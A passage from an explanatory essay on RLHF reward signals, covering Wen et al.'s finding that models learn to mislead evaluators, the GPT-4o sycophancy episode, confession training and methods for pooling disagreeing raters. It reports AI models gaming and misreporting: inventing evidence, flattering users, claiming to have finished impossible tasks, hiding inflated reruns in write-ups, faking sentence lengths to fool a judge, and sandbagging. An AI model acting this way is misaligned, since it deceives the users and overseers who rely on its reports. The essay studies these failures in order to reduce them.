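*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who judge them without anyone intending it. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive people.

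The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

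For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One learned from the judgements of people whom other researchers had asked to do their best, with no time limit. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. It chose two because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

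Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The 10 programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

RLHF raised approval in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

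| | Reading, untimed judgements | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Because correctness hardly changed, we can estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving one more answer always raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. In programming, the two rates rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers received about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval. With the reward from untimed judgements, approvals of wrong answers rose by about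 10.8 points and approvals of right ones fell by about 4.8. An error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. The trained model supported one wrong answer with made-up figures on the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot.

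In one programming example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%. The evaluator's own tests revealed errors in the original model's program but not in the trained model's, which was worse. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore had to rely on tests, when they might otherwise have found the errors by reading the code, as METR's maintainers did.

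I would not describe the programming result as learning to deceive. The training reward came from two automatic tests, and no person or model read the code during training, so the model was never rewarded for confusing a reader. It learned to pass simple tests, and the evaluators happened to rely on simple tests too. A program also contains no claim about how well it works. The reading task is better evidence about honesty, because there the reward model scored the model's arguments, and in some of them the model misreported what the passage contained.

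Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness, which meant choosing the right answer or passing all the benchmark's tests. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved this time, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the increase in approved errors was much smaller. So the inaccurate reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused most of the harm. But the accurate reward did not produce good explanations. Readers often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, as one would expect when only the choice of answer is rewarded.

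Whether the evaluators count as experts depends on the task. The paper calls them experts, and the team screened them, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who read well but had no special knowledge of the passages' subjects. The programmers were students experienced in Python, some of whom had entered programming contests. The evaluators were well above the level of ordinary crowd raters, but a professional with a whole afternoon might have caught many of the errors. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. Their results show that RLHF can mislead capable people who are short of time, and plenty of preference data comes from people who have even less time.

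Careful judgements in the training data did not prevent the problem. On the reading task, evaluators' errors increased most when the reward model had learned from people with no time limit. But that model only estimated those people's judgements, so training may have exploited the model's mistakes rather than theirs.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of this kind in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was only one of several changes. Others affected how the model used memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

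The expert testers who felt the model was slightly off were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for model behaviour well. They were experts in how a chatbot should behave, not in medicine, law or the other subjects users might ask about. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It released the update because the small group of users who tried it had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

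OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

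Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A model that praises a bad plan misreports its assessment if it would have criticised the same plan when asked neutrally. But sycophancy does not always involve a false statement; for example, encouraging somebody to send an angry message can harm them without misreporting anything.

The case is weaker evidence about clicks than many summaries suggest, because several things changed at once. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Nobody can tell from the release how the model would have behaved with the clicks alone, or without them.

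It is also weaker evidence for experts. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A vague sense that something is wrong may be a good reason to investigate, but to judge how far to trust it, we would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Users' early approval also supported the release, though their feedback a few days later helped to end it.

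OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over problems with honesty or personality even when users seemed to like the model.

### Why users prefer agreement

A controlled experiment can isolate effects that the GPT-4o release could not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

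The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeing models more and were 13% more inclined to use them again. Agreement made them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Making the replies sound warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change these judgements, so the effect seems to come from what the model endorsed, not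 from friendly wording.

We can estimate how strongly a reward model would favor agreement based on this preference. In the live conversations, people rated the agreeing chatbot 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The reported confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeing chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time, which would be a lead of 0.37 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The lead is small, but training could still exploit it because agreement is easy to produce. The estimate is rough because each participant talked to only one chatbot, so nobody compared the two directly.

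Asking users to rate honesty instead of quality might not help. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and their ratings of the model's integrity rose by 6% to 9%. A developer who trained on those ratings could reward flattery while trying to reward honesty.

The experiments leave some doubt about what people were responding to. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore be a dislike of criticism. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, so some of the endorsements may have been deserved. All the participants lived in the United States.

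Cheng and colleagues did not ask therapists or mediators to rate the same replies either. The therapists in the study of mental health answers gave chatbots high marks for encouragement and respect, so we can't assume that professionals would prefer the critical replies. Neither study shows whether therapists would have noticed undeserved encouragement.

### Whether expert judges make models honest

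Experts can catch false statements that users miss. If training then removes those statements, the model becomes more honest. But a model can also respond to a strict judge by making its false statements harder to catch. In either case, the judge sees fewer faults.

Suppose a model's research reports contain 100 false statements, and an expert notices 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training on the expert's approval removes each kind of false statement at the rate the expert notices it, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. Now suppose that only half of the 72 obvious statements the expert noticed become true, and the model rewords the other half to be as hard to notice as the subtle ones.

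| | False statements | Noticed by the expert | Missed by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| After training, with corrections only | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| After training, with half reworded | 62 | 13 | 49 |

With corrections only, the reports improve greatly, although the expert catches about a third of the false statements instead of three quarters. With half reworded, the expert sees far fewer faults than before but misses nearly twice as many. The expert would have much the same impression of the reports in both cases.

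The results of Wen and colleagues are closer to the last row. They measured how often judges approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in approval came from a change in the wrong answers themselves. The row that describes training with better judges depends on whether it is easier for the model to tell the truth than to hide a fault from them.

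Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that better judges will probably not be enough for some tasks. They are concerned with AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria. Others, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, have no clear criteria, but people judge them well anyway. The difficult tasks have no clear criteria and human judgement of them is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much we can learn about a more powerful model from an experiment on a small test model.

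On such tasks, experts may share the same mistake. Averaging many judgements removes individual slips but not shared errors. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and polling more physicists would not have corrected them. Experiments and a better theory eventually did. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction may come too late for AI safety, because the test that exposes a wrong safety assessment could be the release of a dangerous system.

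AI agents may also make mistakes that experts would not think to look for. An agent might name a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might never check the file names. AI agents can also produce far more work than people can review carefully.

The paper accepts that selection, training, better tools and structured deliberation could all improve judges' judgement, but considers these measures "likely to be insufficient". It supports this with an argument rather than an experiment, and how many tasks are this hard to judge remains an open question. The researchers also propose testing oversight methods on tasks that only experts can judge, treating the experts' verdicts as correct. They therefore trust expert judgement in some areas, and their argument applies most strongly where nobody yet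 has reliable expertise.

Models already misreport their work in cases that are much easier to check. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts. Such claims are easy to check because the developer who made the task impossible knows that no model can have completed it.

A more realistic example comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements from rerunning experiments, Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's technique did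 not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression than their transcripts. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true figure. Both models recognised in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

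Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little and drew heavily on existing work. Owen and Bye note that this was not directly false, but it still fails the definition of honesty used here because a reader could not learn from the write-ups what the models had done and found. The researchers could not tell how much the models were cheating deliberately and how much they were confused or incoherent.

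The experiment did not compare models trained by different kinds of judges, so it cannot show whether expert judges had made these models more or less honest. But it does show that expert judges need to see the transcripts and check every result. Owen and Bye uncovered the overstatements by doing both. An expert who read only the write-up could not have counted the reruns, and a reward based on that expert's approval would have favoured leaving them out.

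Asking the model to show its reasoning only partly solves the problem, because rewarding the reasoning it shows can change what it shows without changing what it does.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

Another approach is to avoid penalizing the model for honest reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version. The model answers the user as usual and then receives a request for a confession, a second output that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult decisions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Neither that score nor anything the confession admits affects the reward for the answer.

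Under this scheme, the model that hard-coded the invoice total could get the full reward for making the screen look right, and a second reward for then reporting that other invoices would still be wrong. With a single reward, reporting this would probably have reduced the judge's approval.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, so we can't tell from it what share of the misbehaviour went unconfessed. The model would have left 11% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%.

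Another experiment used a deliberately weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

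*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same judge could encourage cheating in a model's answer but honesty in its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might still fool the judge 50% of the time. But an admission comes with evidence, and checking one fault that the model has pointed out is much easier than searching the whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts true admissions 95% of the time, confessing earns more than denying.

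By the same reasoning, the method could fail on faults that are both subtle and complicated. If the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time but understand a true admission only 90% of the time, denial earns more reward. Tasks with such faults are likely the kind that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Separating the rewards removes the conflict between looking successful and telling the truth, but someone or something still has to judge the confession.

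A model also can't confess a mistake it hasn't detected. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its error. Wen and colleagues found a possible sign of the same difficulty. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting deliberately planted flaws in programs, but did little better than guessing on the errors that remained after RLHF. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked those programs as wrong, in which case asking for a confession would not have revealed much either.

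In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that confession training mainly changed what models reported when they had misbehaved. Models more often stated plainly that they had failed an objective, whereas before training they had often said they were unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to keep its score below the level at which the developers would not release it.

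Because a confession has a fixed form, a model may also answer honestly about every instruction on the list and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its ordinary reasoning, which has no such form, may reveal more. In many of the researchers' early comparisons, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did better than one that read its confession, although some of those tests measured outside influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing. Confessions still work, however, when the model produces no written reasoning.

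Confession training also adjusts the same model that does the main task, so it could affect performance on that task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a small add-on to report honestly instead. Developers switch the add-on off during the main task and on when they want a report, so training it cannot change how the model does the task.

OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find problems, and they do not prevent shortcuts. If developers reduced an answer's reward whenever the model confessed, the model would again have a reason not to confess. But they could learn from a confession that the invoice test checks only one total, and add more invoices so that the hard-coded answer would no longer earn a reward.

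## Whose judgement a reward model should learn

Confessions and better tests give judges more information, but judges with the same information can still disagree. If the developer doesn't choose whose judgement a reward model learns, the model will favour the judgement of whichever group casts the most votes.

Suppose users cast 70% of the votes on two answers, A and B, and choose A 80% of the time. Experts cast the other 30% and choose A 10% of the time. A then gets 59% of all votes (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10), and a reward model fitted to them scores A 0.36 points above B. Fitted to the users' votes alone, the model would score A 1.39 points above B, and fitted to the experts' votes alone, it would score A 2.20 points below B. The pooled model learns a mild preference for A that neither group holds.

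The users' opinion prevailed because they cast more votes, not because anyone decided it should. If they had cast less than 57% of the total, B would have come out ahead without anyone changing their mind. Expert votes usually cost more, so the budget may determine the outcome.

### What pooling does to votes

A reward model's input normally includes the request and the answers but not who voted. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects votes but is missing from this input, such as the rater's income or the instructions the rater received.

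They prove that, with enough votes on randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against each of the others. This rule can give the highest score to an answer even when most raters prefer a different one. Suppose 60% of raters are users who rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% are experts who rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the votes against each rival, so it averages 60%. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, so it averages 70% and scores highest.

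The users could change this by voting dishonestly. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Votes also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. In another of their examples, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose this makes 80% of customers better off by one point each and the other 20% worse off by ten. The change would win 80% of the votes but leave customers worse off by an average of 1.2 points. The conflict here is among users, so deciding to learn from users would not settle which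 users to learn from.

### Splits and near ties

A score difference near zero can mean that all the raters find two answers about equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half the other. A developer might want to treat these cases differently, because when raters are split, either answer will disappoint many people.

Raters often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* counted the pairs on which raters chose opposite winners, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such disagreements occurred in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has two experts and two crowd raters per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair. The paper then examined samples of these disagreements and sorted their likely causes into ten types. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

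| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
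| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements, which suggests that raters differed more often about what they wanted than about whether an answer was right. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. They could have missed some errors for the same reasons a rater would, so the true share may be higher.

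Reward models with a single score recognised these splits poorly, giving divided pairs about as large a score difference as pairs on which raters agreed. On MultiPref, the researchers tested whether a small difference could identify strongly divided pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A standard model trained on majority verdicts scored 0.46, and one trained on every vote scored 0.44. Training on every vote made the model less decisive in general, even where raters agreed.

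One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Suppose the predicted difference between two answers averages zero, and a difference within half a point counts as a tie while one beyond 1.5 points counts as a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts that 95% of raters will call a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that only 20% will, and that 45% will strongly prefer one answer or the other. A model of this kind predicted individual votes as accurately as the standard model. It scored 0.62 at finding divided pairs, which means it would still rank a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about 38% of the time.

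Knowing where raters split can be useful even if nobody resolves the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a similar model on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It identified answers on which the two aims conflicted. When the researchers lowered the scores of those answers, the reward model became much less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

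Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, almost exactly as often as in pairs on which they agreed.

### Methods for mixed raters

Some methods try to work out which raters to trust. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each pair has one true preference and that each rater reports it with a certain reliability. Their method alternates between two steps. It first estimates the chance that each vote is correct:

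w = pη / (pη + (1 - p)(1 - η))

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives the rater's choice, and η is the rater's estimated reliability. The method then retrains the model using these chances as weights, and sets each rater's reliability to the average chance that their votes are correct.

The method is good at catching careless labels. One request in the training data asked for only a number giving the topic of a text. The answer labelled as better gave the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems. The method estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

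Cao and colleagues also tried the method on MultiPref, which has 227 raters. An AI judge that adjusts for length chose between each model's answer and a reference answer. A Llama model's win rate was 36.7% with ordinary training on the same votes and 41.1% with their method. A Mistral model's rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

But the method can treat a correct minority as noise. Suppose the model has learned the users' view from the pooled data and gives A an 80% chance on every pair. An expert who chooses B 90% of the time starts with an estimated reliability of 0.90. If the model's predictions don't change, that estimate falls to 0.72, 0.44 and 0.23 over three rounds. Once the estimated chance that a vote is correct drops below one half, training treats the vote as evidence for the opposite choice, so the experts' votes for B would strengthen the case for A.

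An expert who disagreed with users on only one pair in ten would still be rated highly reliable, so the risk of discounting experts depends on how often the two groups differ. Cao and colleagues found that their method rated most MultiPref raters as highly reliable and discounted some others, but they do not report whether those others included experts. The improved win rates can't settle this either, because an AI judge might share the majority's mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the method could treat wrong labels as reliable if the starting model were badly misaligned.

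More votes do not necessarily help. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies a related method to groups of language models that answer the same questions. It shows that the answers can in principle reveal each model's reliability if at least three of the models do better or worse than chance, but the estimation may still reach a wrong solution.

Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, study how to combine answers when a few experts are mixed in with many non-experts. They note that most methods reinforce the majority and so fail when it is wrong. Their method looks for people who agree with one another unusually often, since people who know the answer tend to give the same one while guesses scatter. With five options and experts who are right 80% of the time, two experts agree on 65% of questions, but an expert and a guesser agree on only 20%. Applying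 existing methods only to answers from the group that agreed most made them much more accurate on six sets of specialist questions, on subjects from medicine to Pokémon.

However, users who prefer a polished answer aren't guessing. In the pooled example, two users agree 68% of the time and two experts 82%, so the method would probably find the experts. In MultiPref, where two experts disagreed about half the time, the method might well pick out a group of like-minded users instead.

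Another approach is to keep several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of them and weights each one so that the weighted share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the pooled example, models with 59% of the weight would prefer A and models with 41% would prefer B. A developer could then show users both kinds of answer, let them choose one, or vary the answers in those proportions.

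On four datasets, two to four such models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks the same winner for a pair. That standard is fairly easy to beat, because a single model that always picks A has a squared error of 0.17 (0.41²) in the example, whereas an ordinary reward model can predict a 59% vote share exactly. The advantage of using several models comes later, when a language model is trained. A language model that maximises the ordinary score will nearly always give answer A, so people who prefer B will rarely get it.

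The method does not require data on who cast each vote, but it can't recover that information. A 59% share could come from the users and experts in the example or from one group of people who all lean slightly towards A. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many combinations of preferences can produce the same vote shares. They also accept that matching those shares may be inappropriate on highly contested or sensitive issues. Matching them would also be a poor policy for factual questions. If 41% of raters prefer an answer with a dangerous dose, the model still should not give that answer 41% of the time.

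Developers can also keep more of the disagreement in the labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. They trained seven models with each of five methods of handling disagreement and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

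| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | -0.242 |
| The average rating | -0.229 |
| The majority rating | -0.158 |
| One rater's rating | -0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | -0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though an average hides who disagreed. Much of the benefit may come from keeping intermediate ratings, which a majority vote discards, rather than from preserving minority views. Requiring full agreement probably did badly because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, which left little data.

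The study ends with the question of how developers should balance signals from experts and users, but it did not compare those groups. Its raters were lay people, whose differences in gender, ethnicity and political views also mattered. For example, men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's.

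Collecting several votes on every pair of answers is expensive. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model judge each pair ten times, and required the reward model to score the two answers further apart when those judgements agreed. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated public preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 on questions with one correct answer. The test was small and indirect, because three people produced the estimates by guessing how ten others would vote.

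These methods depend on different assumptions about why raters disagree. Weighting raters by reliability suits questions with one right answer, such as a drug dose, while using a set of reward models suits questions of taste. Someone has to decide which kind of question the raters are answering before choosing a method.

### Three roles for a rater

Whose judgement a reward model should learn depends partly on what the raters' votes are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff could handle. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to settle a question because they represent the people it affects.

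A rater's role affects how developers should choose and check raters. OpenAI selected contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and the researchers wrote that they were training the model on their own preferences. Selecting for agreement makes sense if contractors are there to apply the researchers' judgement, but not if they are meant to be a representative panel, because it would remove people who disagree with the company. Agreement between raters is a good sign if they are checking a drug dose, but it isn't needed if they are reporting their tastes.

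The easiest argument to make for learning from experts is that they provide evidence about facts. Users can provide evidence about what they need, and some people would also learn from users because they think users should have authority over the result.

### The argument for experts

The argument assumes that users approve of faulty work because they don't notice the faults, and there is good evidence for this. Evaluators in a study by Wen and colleagues approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, and people flattered by a chatbot often called it objective.

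It also assumes that users would object if they knew about the faults. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment lowered their ratings once they learned what they had bought. But a reader may still enjoy a passage after hearing that a critic finds it full of clichés.

Next, experts must be able to notice the faults, which takes time and the right information as well as training.

Finally, experts' votes must depend mainly on such faults. If all this is true, learning from experts serves the users' own wishes.

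The assumption about what drives experts' votes is the easiest to challenge. A maintainer may reject a patch because it breaks a naming rule that users never see. Doctors benefit professionally when AI advises people to see a doctor, and novelists compete with AI that writes fiction. But these interests don't always determine their votes. Therapists and trained writers who didn't know the source sometimes preferred AI text to work by people in their own field.

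A developer can reduce the influence of convention and self-interest by asking experts to name the fault and counting only faults that would matter to the user. "This gives the right total for one invoice only" would count, and "we don't name functions like that" usually wouldn't. This rule can miss real faults, because experts can't always explain what they have noticed. Some conventions also help users later, because the user will pay for extra hours if the next programmer can't follow the code.

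Experts also disagree with one another, so the developer must choose which ones to ask. Whichever experts the developer chooses, their judgements will still reflect any interest or convention that the whole profession shares.

### The argument for users

The argument for learning from users is simpler. The work is supposed to serve their purposes, which they know better than anyone else. A teacher who asks for an explanation of interest rates knows it is for a class of twelve-year-olds, but an economist judging the answer may not.

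To conclude from this that reward models should learn from users' votes, we must also assume that users can tell whether an answer serves their purpose and that they are the ones affected by the result.

Users often can't tell whether an agent has done the work properly. A client who never learns that an agent skipped most of the contracts will keep approving its reports. Defenders of user feedback can reply that users should judge the work later, after they have seen the consequences. This worked well in the artificial shop, but it doesn't help with faults that stay hidden.

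The result often affects people other than the user, such as the customer who receives the wrong invoice. When Cheng and colleagues gave people flattering advice about a dispute, fewer of them apologised to the other person, who had no chance to rate the advice. The Pell Grant example shows that users can also harm one another.

Adults' right to make bad choices for themselves is a good reason to let users adjust their own chatbot's style, but a much weaker reason to train a shared reward model on their votes, because those votes change the answers that everybody gets.

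Users can't claim to speak for the public either. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, describes users, study participants and people who volunteer reports as different publics, each with limits as a source of feedback. Records of real conversations show what people ask for but usually not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Academic researchers can ask participants about this, but they typically pay no more than $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and it is unclear how the low pay affects who takes part. Dai also mentions poll results showing that Claude users were generally positive about AI while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

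In Coyne's account, raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. People who happen to click a thumbs-up button meet neither condition. Their votes are still valuable evidence of what users want, but the developer remains responsible for how it uses them.

### Dividing the question

The two arguments seem strongest on different points, so a developer could let users set the aim, have experts judge the means, and check both with tests or later results. This would work only if aims and means can be separated, each group knows its own part better, and the checks can reveal mistakes. Neither group would then outvote the other. In the pooled example, users might have preferred A because it was easier to follow, and experts B because it was more accurate. A developer who asked about each quality separately could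 look for an answer that is both easy to follow and accurate.

Coyne recommends a similar division. He would have raters with relevant knowledge judge facts such as a dose, and a representative sample report what the community finds offensive. A representative panel would decide whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. He leaves style largely to the developer, which has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Many users would probably like a say in style too, and Coyne acknowledges that raters may know more than the developer about what customers prefer.

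But someone has to decide where the aim ends and the means begin. Suppose the user must send the invoice by five o'clock. A maintainer sees the hard-coded total as a bad means. For the user, speed is part of the aim, and a clearly marked stopgap may be what they need today. One solution is to give the user the expert's forecast, such as "this corrects one invoice, and a full repair will take until tomorrow", before asking for a choice. Developers could show raters the same forecast when they collect votes. The choice would still depend on which consequences the expert thought worth mentioning.

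Someone must also combine the separate judgements. Suppose one medical answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for reassurance, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. The more accurate answer ranks higher only if accuracy gets more than two thirds of the weight, and the right weight cannot be determined from the physicians' or the patients' scores.

Coyne admits he leaves the question of weights open, but he observes that a single reward always contains weights, whether or not anyone chose them. The developer could avoid some trade-offs by requiring answers to reach a minimum standard of accuracy and letting users choose among those that do. This resembles the filter Ye and colleagues applied to right answers, with the roles reversed so that the check on correctness comes first. The minimum standard would stop reassurance from making up for a dangerous mistake, although somebody would still have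 to set it.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Judges have limited freedom to decide because they follow precedents, and cases develop slowly enough for others to review and correct the results. Raters don't explain their choices, and training can spread the effect of a single choice across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues found that raters often used their freedom arbitrarily in two safety datasets. They propose measuring which principles raters put first when principles conflict. This would show developers the order of priorities that the reward model is about to learn, though not whether that order is right.

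### An invoice, a symptom and a short story

The three positions lead to the same verdict in only some cases. These are the likely verdicts for the invoice, a person who reports being tired and unable to concentrate, and a short story.

| | Experts decide | Users decide on sight | Users set the aim and experts judge the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Repair the rounding function | Either reply, perhaps the more confident one | Repair it, unless the user needs only this invoice today |
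| Tiredness | Careful advice with no false reassurance | Perhaps the most comforting answer | Careful advice in the tone users prefer |
| Short story | The more distinctive prose | The story that is easier to follow | Unclear, because style may be part of the aim |

In the invoice case, the user and the maintainer will mostly come to agree, because the user will want the same repair once the next total comes out wrong. Testing the code on many invoices would lead to much the same judgement without asking either of them, though it wouldn't detect code that will be hard to change.

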